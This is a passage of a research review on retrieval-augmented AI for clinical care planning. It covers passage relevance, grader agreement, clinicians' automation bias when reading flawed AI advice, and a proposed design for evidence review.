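Under the grading standard, a passage counted as relevant even if it only partly supported a statement and the reader had to supply some outside knowledge, but a passage that contradicted a statement counted as irrelevant. In one example used to train graders, the statement was that people with diabetes should avoid sweets, and the passage advised limiting sweets to once or twice a week. The correct label was "no support". A clinician reviewing evidence might well want to read that passage, because it shows that sources differ. The 22% figure may therefore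 understate how many passages are worth reading, although such contradictions probably account for few of the other 78%.

Any reader could easily catch some of the errors. When asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the system retrieved text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama's answer described her. Catching others would take more knowledge. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly classified a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal. With retrieval, it classified the level as abnormal, apparently because a passage gave 25 ng/mL as the upper limit. The passage was on the right topic, so a reviewer would have to know that its limit did not apply to this case.

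### What the models did with the passages

Both models were poor at picking out the relevant passages. On average, GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per question. Of the retrieved passages it cited, 41% were relevant (precision), and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available (recall). Llama had a precision of 43% and a recall of 28%. Llama also took 38% of its references from outside the retrieved set, and the researchers could not confirm the existence of 77% of these.

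Citations are an imperfect guide to what a model used, because it can use a passage without citing it or cite one for something it would have written anyway. But a clinician who later checks the answer sees only the citations, and more than half of the retrieved passages they pointed to were irrelevant.

Retrieval also failed to improve the answers. With retrieval, the share of answers containing no factual error fell by 6 percentage points from 68% for GPT-4o and by 1 point from 39.5% for Llama. The share containing every must-have statement fell by 2.5 points for both models. These losses are small. Six points is 12 answers out of 200, and graders often disagreed about factuality, so the results are better evidence that this kind of retrieval did not help than that it did much harm.

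The table shows completeness as the share of must-have statements that each model's answers covered, without and with retrieval.

| Passage supporting the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

The bottom row matters most for evidence review. When the search missed a fact, Llama was less likely to mention that fact than if it had received no passages at all. The passages it did receive seem to have displaced facts it could have supplied without them. A gap in the retrieved set can therefore make a plan worse, and a clinician who fills the gap might gain more than the missing fact. The gains in the top row are less encouraging than they look, because they follow partly from how the category is defined. A model that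 cites a passage on some point has usually written about that point.

Irrelevant passages reduced accuracy less, at least for the stronger model. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its claims were true, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 93.8% and 85.5%. Part of this difference may arise because well-known facts are easier to find and to get right. If the pattern holds for current models, reviewers should spend less time deleting irrelevant passages and more time looking for missing ones.

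### How well the graders agreed

Two people independently graded a sample of the material at each stage. Kim and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when graders always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

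The correction for chance matters because most passages are plainly irrelevant. Suppose two graders judge 100 pairs of a passage and a statement. They agree that 8 passages support their statements and that 88 do not, and they disagree on 4. Shuffling all their ratings at random would produce disagreement on about 18 pairs, so alpha is 1 − 4/18, or about 0.78. The graders agree on 96 of the 100 pairs, but on only 8 of the 12 passages that at least one of them considers supportive.

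| Judgment | Graders | Items graded twice | Alpha (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which passage did this reference come from? | Students and graduates | 416 | 0.926 (0.906–0.944) |
| Does this passage support this statement? | Students and graduates | 1,280 | 0.757 (0.638–0.852) |
| Does this answer contain this statement? | Residents and fellows | 328 | 0.742 (0.666–0.812) |
| Is this claim true? | Residents and fellows | 972 | 0.512 (0.372–0.636) |

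When alpha is about 0.5, doctors can still disagree often about which claims are false. Suppose two doctors agree that 89 claims out of 100 are true and 4 are false, and disagree on the other 7. They agree on 93% of the claims, but alpha is 0.50 because they agree on only 4 of the 11 claims that either doctor marks false. A hospital that relied on one doctor to check finished answers would get quite different corrections depending on who was on duty.

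In the third row of the table, the residents and fellows who disagreed about whether claims were true agreed well about whether the same answers contained particular statements. This counts against the idea that people judge passages more reliably than answers, which would favour evidence review. The kind of question probably explains more of the difference in agreement than the kind of text. Whether a text contains a given fact has a fairly definite answer, whereas judging whether a claim is true depends on what each doctor knows and, as Kim and colleagues note, on experience. A reviewer is therefore likely to be more consistent when looking for specific items than when deciding whether the evidence is good in general.

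The agreement figure of 0.757 has a wide confidence interval, partly because it is based on only 1,280 pairs, about 4% of the total and equivalent to 80 statements checked against 16 passages each. Agreement also does not establish accuracy, because two students can share a misunderstanding that a specialist would correct.

### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues then tested two ways of improving the search. The first was a filter that used Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the graders' labels for 3,200 passages, to predict whether a passage contained evidence for a question. It kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. GPT-4o without this training kept only 32% of the relevant passages. The trained filter still discarded about a third of the relevant passages, which would be a serious loss if they included the only one on dosing in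 kidney disease.

The second was to rewrite the query. The model first answered the question, with its reasoning, and the system then used that answer as the search query. The filter classified 32% of the passages found by the new queries as relevant, up from 13%, but no person graded them. As with MedPlan's second search, a wrong first answer makes the system search for the wrong condition.

Kim and colleagues tested two methods on five sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Using both methods together raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12.0 points on one set and 8.2 on another, compared with no retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets but did not improve on the other three, where it already did well.

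On the set with the largest gain, most of the improvement came from ordinary retrieval with a long list of passages. Llama scored 52.8% without retrieval, 62.0% with an ordinary search that returned 32 passages, and 64.8% when the researchers added the filter and the rewritten query. The new methods helped more on another set, MedQA, where Llama scored 67.2% without retrieval, 66.0% with 16 ordinary passages, and 76.2% with both methods.

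The students' labels trained the filtering software, but nobody looked at the passages for an exam question before the model answered it. The results are good evidence that better passages can lead to better answers, but only weak evidence for having clinicians review passages, because a clinician at the bedside might choose them better or worse than the software did and would certainly take longer.

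### Smaller libraries and newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and current models probably make better use of the passages they receive. But using a newer model to write the answers would not change the low share of relevant passages, which depends on the search software and the library.

A smaller library can change retrieval performance a great deal. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of 300 NICE guidelines in 10,195 passages, whereas Kim and colleagues' library included nearly 30 million passages from Wikipedia alone. Across 7,901 queries, recall from the NICE library was 81% for the first passage and 99.1% for the first ten.

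These figures are much higher than a coverage of 33%, but the task was also easier. Recall of 81% from a single passage is possible only if most queries had just one passage to find, while Kim and colleagues' questions had nearly ten must-have statements each. A care plan is more like Kim and colleagues' questions because it needs several different facts. A system could therefore find the right passage for 99% of simple queries and still miss something for many patients. Seven experts also took part in Lewis and colleagues' evaluation, but they assessed the system's answers, not the passages.

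Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, with a library of one document, the German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. They wrote 50 questions from the guideline and noted in advance which section answered each one. They then used software to compare these notes with the search logs, and recall was 92% for the first five passages. With this method, researchers need experts only once and can then test any number of search systems. However, a passage from another section counts as a miss even if it answers the question equally well.

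Retrieval clearly helped in the German study. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the answers of five models with and without the guideline. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average. The share of answers with a fabricated or contradicted claim fell from 42% to 4%. The gain in accuracy was large for the weaker models and too small to distinguish from chance for GPT-5 (0.30 points, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.66). The results probably differ from those of Kim and colleagues because every question in the German study had an answer in the one document that the system searched.

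In a further test, Vollmer and colleagues skipped the search and gave one model, DeepSeek, the correct guideline section for each question. This is the closest any of these studies comes to perfect evidence review. DeepSeek's accuracy was 4.08 without the guideline, 4.44 with ordinary retrieval and 4.96 with the correct section. The judge found no fabricated claims when the model had the correct section.

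Missed sections can't explain all of the 0.52-point gap between 4.44 and 4.96. If the search missed the right section for 8% of questions, and each miss lowered the score by the maximum of four points, the average would fall by 0.32. The rest of the gap probably comes from questions where the model received the right section along with four distracting passages, or received only a fragment of it. A reviewer could fix both problems by removing passages or opening the full section. But whoever matched sections to questions already knew the answers, so the result is the most a reviewer could achieve.

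Three oral and maxillofacial surgeons also graded the answers. The researchers had removed citations and other obvious clues, but the surgeons could still tell whether an answer had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, which may have influenced their scores. The custom version of GPT-5 with access to the guideline scored 3.80 in the first round of grading and 4.78 in the second. Yet in the second round the surgeons agreed with each other almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation (another measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect) of 0.965. Graders who share an expectation can agree closely and still be wrong. This could also happen when clinicians grade passages, if they can see that one comes from a prestigious journal or a familiar guideline.

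### Retrieval methods for sickle cell care plans

Leite, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System with Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Care Planning Generation*, studied full care plans. A specialist in sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, wrote ten emergency cases, such as a stroke or a severe pain crisis. GPT-4.1 worked through possible diagnoses, tests, treatment and a final plan for each case, searching Brazilian paediatric protocols at each of the first three stages.

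They compared three search methods with a version that did not search. The first was ordinary similarity search. The second searched only passages tagged with the right disease and type of protocol. The third arranged the protocols as a tree, in which each branch had a title and a short description. The model read this outline, chose the branches that fitted the patient and received their full text.

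Three physicians graded each plan without knowing which method had produced it. Average scores were similar with and without retrieval, and safety averaged above 4 out of 5. But tree search led to fewer clinically unsafe plans than similarity search, a difference that matters because the number of unsafe plans can change while the average stays the same. With only ten cases, a few plans could account for the difference.

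The physicians graded finished plans, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would have spotted bad passages. It does give some idea of how much work reviewing passages would take. Similarity search returned five passages at each of three stages, so a reviewer would have had up to 15 to read for one plan. She would have had to review them in three rounds, because the choice of tests depends on the diagnoses and the choice of treatment depends on both. Tree search might be easier to check because an outline also shows the branches that the model did not choose, but Leite and colleagues did not test this.

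### Grading without a list of answers

The main problem in applying Kim and colleagues' results to evidence review is that the graders had a list of must-have statements, taken from a reference answer, and so knew which facts to look for. A clinician who reviews evidence before a plan exists must first work out what the plan requires, and two clinicians may well come up with different lists. The alpha of 0.757 measures agreement only on the next step, looking for the listed facts, so it probably overstates how well reviewers would agree at the bedside.

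The size of the overstatement is unclear. The factuality grades offer a rough comparison, since the residents and fellows had no checklist for that task and alpha fell to 0.512. But they had the reference answer, which a bedside reviewer lacks, and they were judging whether claims were true rather than whether the evidence was complete. Agreement before a plan exists could be even lower for an unfamiliar disease, or quite high for a common decision such as starting an anticoagulant, where most doctors would check the same few things.

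The list is also open to question. It came from one reference answer per question, but there is often more than one good way to treat a patient, so a passage that supports a reasonable alternative would count as irrelevant. For the exam questions, GPT-4o chose the essential statements from explanations written to teach, so some may be background that no doctor would need in order to act. Both problems would make the search look worse than it was.

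The graders also worked in a way that no clinic could copy. For each question, they judged nearly ten statements against 16 passages, making about 154 judgments. At five seconds each, these would take about 13 minutes. A clinician would instead skim the passages and concentrate on the few that seemed relevant. This would be much faster, but the study can't show how many relevant passages she would miss.

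The graders also did not have to judge some of the things that matter most for a plan. They graded each passage separately, so they never had to decide whether the passages together were sufficient or what to do when two conflicted. The support labels did not cover whether a guideline was out of date or how certain its evidence was, and the library contained no patient records. A clinician reviewing evidence for the woman with atrial fibrillation would need to notice that the discharge letter about bleeding is three years old, and none of these grading studies tested whether people notice such problems.

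## Experiments on whether clinicians notice errors

Kim and colleagues' graders had a list of facts to look for and no patient to treat, whereas a clinician using decision support has a case to solve and no warning about errors in what she reads. Several research groups have recreated the clinician's situation by giving doctors or students a case along with AI output, then checking whether errors in the output appear in their answers. Nearly all of these experiments concern answer review, because participants read a finished recommendation or explanation. One comes closest to evidence review because physicians also judged the sources behind each answer.

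### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that researchers in Lahore ran with 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. NEJM AI published the trial in April 2026. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and they could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

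According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their leading diagnosis and their proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

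*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a newsletter article by the physician Sam Ashoo, gives different figures for the same trial, reporting 76% accuracy with error-prone advice and 90% without. The preprint reports both numbers (76.1% and 90.5%), but as scores for the leading diagnosis alone, which was a secondary measure. Under the registered scoring, a reasonable diagnosis earned one point and the best diagnosis two, so 76% is an average score, not the share of cases physicians got right.

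Both averages include the three cases in which neither group was shown a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap in the leading-diagnosis score on the flawed cases was about 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably larger for the physicians who read the advice.

Ashoo also writes that the training made no difference. Sánchez (2026) points out in the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial can't show this because every participant had taken the course. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so although the flawed advice clearly did more harm than the unchanged advice, it might still have been better than no advice.

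Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested on-screen warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from the ratings of three language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians can apparently catch more errors when warnings identify which cases to check. A general reminder seems to help less, judging by the title of a trial with medical students, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026).

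The lowest detection rate comes from a September 2026 study of junior clinicians in npj Digital Medicine. According to Ashoo, the participants read medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters and detected 15.8% of its hallucinations, or made-up statements. He adds that 13% of participants found none, and that detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher.

These figures are less secure than those from the Lahore trial because they rest on Ashoo's summary alone. He doesn't say how often participants flagged true statements, and a detection rate means little without that number, because a clinician who flagged every sentence would detect 100% of the errors. If the figures hold up, the result about stakes is the most worrying, because a busy clinician can't check everything and could reasonably save her attention for the dangerous decisions.

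### Misleading explanations for medical students

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. One group of 37 saw no explanation, another saw a correct AI explanation for each question, and the third saw a misleading one. The misleading explanations were plausible and often argued from accurate premises to a wrong answer. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) gives the results.

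| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the one the misleading text promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence on a 3-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Any explanation made the students more confident, whether or not it was true. In the misleading group, they were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

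Exam questions of this kind usually have four or five options, so students without an explanation did little better than they would have by guessing. The trial therefore shows how people treat an explanation they cannot check. This situation is more typical of a generalist facing an unfamiliar disease than of a specialist.

In the misleading group, about 64% of all answers were the promoted wrong option, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. Correct explanations raised the share of right answers by only two points. This difference is also odd, because if students couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones, both kinds should have persuaded them about equally. The misleading texts may have pointed to a single option more openly. The finding that misleading explanations do harm seems more reliable than the finding that correct ones don't help. Another randomised trial,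 *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found that students with a model's support were more accurate than both students without it and the model alone.

### When the sources are on the screen

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants, unlike those in the trials above, had to judge the evidence behind the advice. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and searches again if it assesses the results as insufficient. They recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries, only three of them residents, and gave each 16 multiple-choice questions.

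For each question, the physician first answered alone. She then saw CORA's answer with its sources and marked each source as supporting or not supporting that answer, whether or not she believed the answer was correct. She could then keep her own answer or change it. The researchers planted no errors in CORA's answers, so CORA made all the mistakes in them.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when using CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The table shows what they did when CORA could have improved or worsened the outcome.

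| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: physician kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer. When no source seemed to support it, they almost always kept their correct answer.

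The difference is large, but it is based on only 48 decisions, and nobody assigned the supportive sources at random. A physician who already half-believes the answer may read its sources more generously. Questions where the literature seems to favour a wrong answer may also be harder in other ways. Since everyone saw the sources, the experiment can't show what physicians would have decided from CORA's answer alone.

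The physicians' ratings helped predict whether CORA's answers were right. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them saw a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. These percentages correspond to 11 wrong answers among the 154 questions with apparent support and 13 among the 38 without it. A reviewer who rejected every answer without apparent support would therefore have stopped 13 of CORA's 24 wrong answers, but would also have rejected 25 right ones.

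Some of those 11 cases may be misreadings, but a source can also support an answer that is wrong for the patient. The summary of the ARISTOTLE trial, for example, could support a wrong answer for the woman with weak kidneys. To catch such an error, a reviewer would have to ask whether the evidence is sufficient for this patient, and Chanda and colleagues did not ask their physicians that.

In everyday use, physicians don't have to mark each source before moving on. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) studied how satisfied physicians were with AI answers to questions from their own practice, and separately checked the references in those answers. In this small study, five physicians at one Israeli hospital each brought five treatment dilemmas to each of two stages (25 dilemmas per stage).

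In the first stage, the physicians themselves questioned GPT-4o, o1 (a model that reasons at length before answering) and OpenEvidence, which specialises in medical literature. In the second, they received four reports on each dilemma without knowing whether each came from a model or a human researcher. They rated reports on a 5-point scale for qualities such as relevance, clarity and reliability. The median rating was 4 in both stages.

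Physicians' satisfaction had little to do with the quality of the references. They were no less satisfied with reports from o1, although about 65% of its references did not exist, and no more satisfied with reports from OpenEvidence, which invented none. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest that automation bias may explain this. A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire did not include checking references, and busy physicians probably didn't check them. The study is decent evidence that satisfaction ratings won't reveal bad citations, but it doesn't show whether these five physicians could have found them.

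Two of the researchers independently checked a sample of the references for relevance and agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91). So the judgment is feasible for someone who takes the time to make it. Several of the authors work for the study's sponsor, although a blinded researcher who had not collected the data did the analysis.

### Links, quotations and explanations

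If clinicians rarely open references, how a system displays them could matter. *When Should I Trust This?*, a 2026 paper on chatbot design, describes experiments outside medicine. People were more confident in an answer that came with sources, which is itself a risk. Checking the sources made them better at telling when to rely on the answer, but some over-reliance remained. There is also some evidence that people engage more with sources that open within the page, for example from a dropdown.

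*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) evaluates models that back each clinical claim with a word-for-word quotation. It argues that an ordinary citation points to a whole web page or paper, which a professional may not have time to search. This seems right, but software did the checking in its tests, so it is still unknown whether clinicians would catch more errors with quotations. Quotations could even hide some errors, because a quoted sentence can look complete without the exception that follows it.

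MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a dermatology experiment that compared different ways of explaining an AI's prediction: a confidence level alone, similar images, a heat map of the important regions, and a plain-language explanation from a language model. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes what appears to be the same study, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. When wrong advice came with a convincing rationale, clinicians' accuracy held steady but laypeople's fell. This is the best evidence here that expertise protects against a persuasive explanation. The two groups aren't fully comparable, however, because clinicians had to propose possible diagnoses for a skin disease, while laypeople only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous.

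### Why errors get past the reader

One proposed explanation is that a language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Hesitation or clumsy wording might make a doctor doubt a colleague, but the model's wrong answers lack these clues. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "plausibility trap". The confidence ratings in Teng and colleagues' trial fit this explanation well.

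Fluency can't fully explain why physicians follow incorrect advice, though. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. People may find it hard to resist advice when they are unsure, whoever gives it.

The effort needed to check advice probably matters more. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can check it by looking at the spot. Sánchez argues that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so a clinician often can't tell which advice to trust. He offers this as a hypothesis to explain the result of a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The physicians' median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74%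 without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Ashoo divides checking an answer into three steps: confirming that the source exists and contains the claim, that the model has interpreted the source properly, and that the conclusion follows from all the evidence for the particular patient. Quotations make the first step fast but help much less with the last, where the plan for the woman with weak kidneys would go wrong.

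Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is the explanation that bears most directly on when the review should happen. A clinician who starts with a finished plan may look for reasons to accept it, in which case forming her own view first should protect her. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, and many still gave up a correct one. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did no worse overall than those who saw it afterwards.

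People can also anchor on their own mistakes, so forming an early opinion helps only if that opinion is good. Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians held on to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions from GPT-4, although their study did not test this.

Errors of omission may need a separate explanation. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors. Still, an unmarked cancer resembles a missing passage because nothing on the screen draws attention to either. A list of ten retrieved passages might likewise make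 a clinician less likely to consider whether a relevant one is missing. That would weaken the best argument for evidence review, which is that it gives clinicians a chance to catch omissions.

### How far the results apply to practice

These experiments contain far more errors than real systems produce, which is the most common objection to them. The Lahore researchers planted errors in half of the cases, and in Teng and colleagues' misleading group every explanation was wrong. But the frequency of errors mainly affects the total harm, and is less informative about the chance that a clinician will miss any one error. Suppose each flawed recommendation lowers the score for the leading diagnosis by 29 points, as estimated for the Lahore trial. If one recommendation in 20 were flawed, the average score would fall by only about 1.5 points, but the patient who received the flawed one would be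 no better off.

Rare errors might also be harder to notice. A clinician who has just read 50 sound answers has little reason to check the next one, but a study participant who finds an obvious mistake in the second case will probably read the third more carefully. The experiments could therefore overstate the total harm while understating how often clinicians miss a given error.

Planted errors may differ from natural ones in both type and number. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that draws on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines and left the assistant's own errors in place. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. Software randomly assigned each consultation to proceed with or without the assistant, and the doctors could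 not use any other reference.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Chance could explain the difference. Doctors made many of the AI's mistakes without any help, so a study that counts every shared error as automation bias will overstate the problem. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. This benefit might shrink if the unaided doctors could look things up. One of the paper's three listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

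Many participants were beginners, which is a serious weakness of Teng and colleagues' trial and of the study of junior clinicians. But the Lahore trial tested qualified physicians, and 20 of Chanda and colleagues' 46 participants had at least ten years of experience after residency.

In a mammography study that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy among very experienced radiologists, but less than among inexperienced ones. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, and made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

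The strongest argument against training reviewers to distrust everything is that correct advice often helps. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians changed nearly five answers from wrong to right for every one they changed from right to wrong, and general distrust would lose much of that benefit. In the same study, when CORA was right but none of its sources seemed to support it, physicians kept their own wrong answer, or at least failed to adopt the right one, in 33 of 50 cases. A good review step has to help clinicians tell right output from wrong, and a drop in how often they agree with the AI does not show that it does.

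### Seeing the evidence before the answer

All the participants in these experiments saw an AI's answer, explanation or prediction, and none reviewed retrieved passages before an answer existed. The experiments therefore did not test whether reviewing evidence first reduces anchoring. It is plausible to infer that it would, because the clinician would not yet have seen a plan to defend.

Retrieved passages can also anchor a clinician, especially if a wrong diagnosis shaped the search, as it could in MedPlan. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians were most likely to give up a correct answer when the sources seemed to contradict it. Passages might have the same effect without an AI answer beside them.

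A direct test would give clinicians the same case and passages, with one required item missing, and randomly vary whether they read the passages before the plan or alongside it. It could also vary how much time they have and whether the sources conflict. None of the trials described here varied either of these.

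## Designs for the review step and the reviewer's screen

A usable review step has to give a clinician a list of required items, like the one Kim and colleagues' graders had, but ask for far fewer judgments than those graders made. None of the systems described below does both for an individual patient's care plan, but several have features worth adopting.

### A procedure for evidence review

The following procedure combines features of published systems with the findings on how clinicians miss errors. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

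1. Before the search, the system proposes a list of required items for the decision, and the clinician corrects it.
2. The system searches for each item separately, in the guideline library, the patient's record or both.
3. The screen groups the passages by item and leaves an item without evidence visibly empty. Each passage carries its source, version and date. Extracts from the record also carry the patient's name and the visit they came from.
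4. For each item, the clinician accepts the evidence, excludes a passage, asks for another search, adds a source of her own or declares the evidence insufficient.
5. Depending on her decisions, the system writes the whole plan, writes only part of it, abstains, or refers the case to a specialist.
6. The system stores exactly what she saw and decided, with document versions and her reasons.

The list comes first because a clinician can't tell from the retrieved passages what the search missed. MDCalc, a company that publishes clinical calculators, describes a case in which a list would help. A resident wants to send home a 65-year-old man who hit his head and briefly lost consciousness. She reports that he is negative on the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a brain scan. But under that rule, being 65 or older is enough to call for a scan. A supervisor who heard only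 her confident summary might overlook the age criterion, but would reach it by going through the criteria one by one.

For common decisions, such as starting an anticoagulant, specialists could write the list once as a template. Software can also draft it, but drafts have gaps. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps experts write clinical guidelines. When two cataract specialists used it to update a recommendation on artificial lenses, the software's draft list of outcomes left out costs and resource use. The specialists added both before the search began. A clinician facing an unfamiliar disease would find such a gap harder to spot, so the procedure probably suits routine decisions best.

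For the 78-year-old woman who may need apixaban, the screen might look like this:

| Required item | What the search returned | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to treat | Guideline on stroke risk | Accept |
| Kidney function | Last week's creatinine and weight | Accept |
| Dose | European and US labels, side by side | Keep both and ask a pharmacist |
| Benefits and harms | Summary of the ARISTOTLE trial | Accept, marked as indirect |
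| Other medicines | This month's medication list | Accept |
| Recent bleeding | Nothing from the past three months | Ask the patient |

The last row depends on each item having its own time limit. Without one, the software could file the three-year-old discharge letter under "recent bleeding", and the item would look complete. The screen should show older extracts separately. The review of the genetics of atrial fibrillation belongs to no item, so it can go at the bottom, where the clinician need not read it.

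The hospital should decide in advance what happens when each kind of information is missing, since a busy clinician will otherwise tend to carry on without it. In this case, the missing bleeding history should delay only the choice of drug. If the pharmacist can't settle the dose, the case should go to a specialist. In an emergency, a clinician who can't wait for an answer should be able to go ahead if they give a reason, and the plan should then state which fact was missing.

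The clinician can also make the evidence worse during review, by excluding a passage because it contradicts her first impression or adding an article that she remembers incorrectly. Requiring a reason for each exclusion would help a little. It would help more if the finished plan listed any excluded passage that contradicted it, so that colleagues reading the plan would know about the disagreement. But reasons take time to write, so the screen should require one only when the clinician overrides the search or goes ahead with an item still open. Declaring the evidence insufficient should take no more effort than accepting it.

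### Who should review what

The prescriber is the best person to check facts about the patient, because she can ask the patient, open the chart and notice when an extract comes from an earlier illness. She should also decide whether the published evidence applies to this patient, since she is responsible for the plan.

A pharmacist is better placed to check doses, interactions and drug labels. In the apixaban case, a pharmacist could explain why the two labels differ and which one applies locally. Most plans would not need a pharmacist's input, so the prescriber could send individual items to the pharmacist and review the rest.

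A medical librarian would do most of the work between cases, by removing withdrawn guidelines, adding missing documents and repairing badly built queries. In the cataract update, for example, the software's first search returned 9,740 records, and this fell to 1,111 when the specialists told it to include only randomised trials and systematic reviews. They gave the instruction in ordinary language and the software translated it into search syntax, so clinicians can repair some queries themselves.

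This division of labour is based on reasoning about what each profession knows, not on a study comparing them. Its main danger is that each reviewer assumes another has checked an item. Assigning each item to one named reviewer and showing the prescriber which items are still unchecked would reduce that danger. Small clinics and night shifts may have no pharmacist or librarian available, so the prescriber there would have to decide with some items unchecked.

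### What reviewers can see and change in four systems

GUIDE is one of four recent systems that involve clinicians in different ways. *Guideline-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Ophthalmic Clinical Decision Support* (Chen, Cui and Cao, 2026) presents Oph-Guid-RAG, which answers questions about eye disease. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, which drafts replies to patients who have questions after treatment. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor for reports on how well patients with chronic diseases follow their treatment.

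| System | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | The draft question, the search protocol, and a table of studies with a reason for each decision | The question, the search, the choice of studies, extracted data and certainty ratings | 38 review questions from NICE guidelines and one live update |
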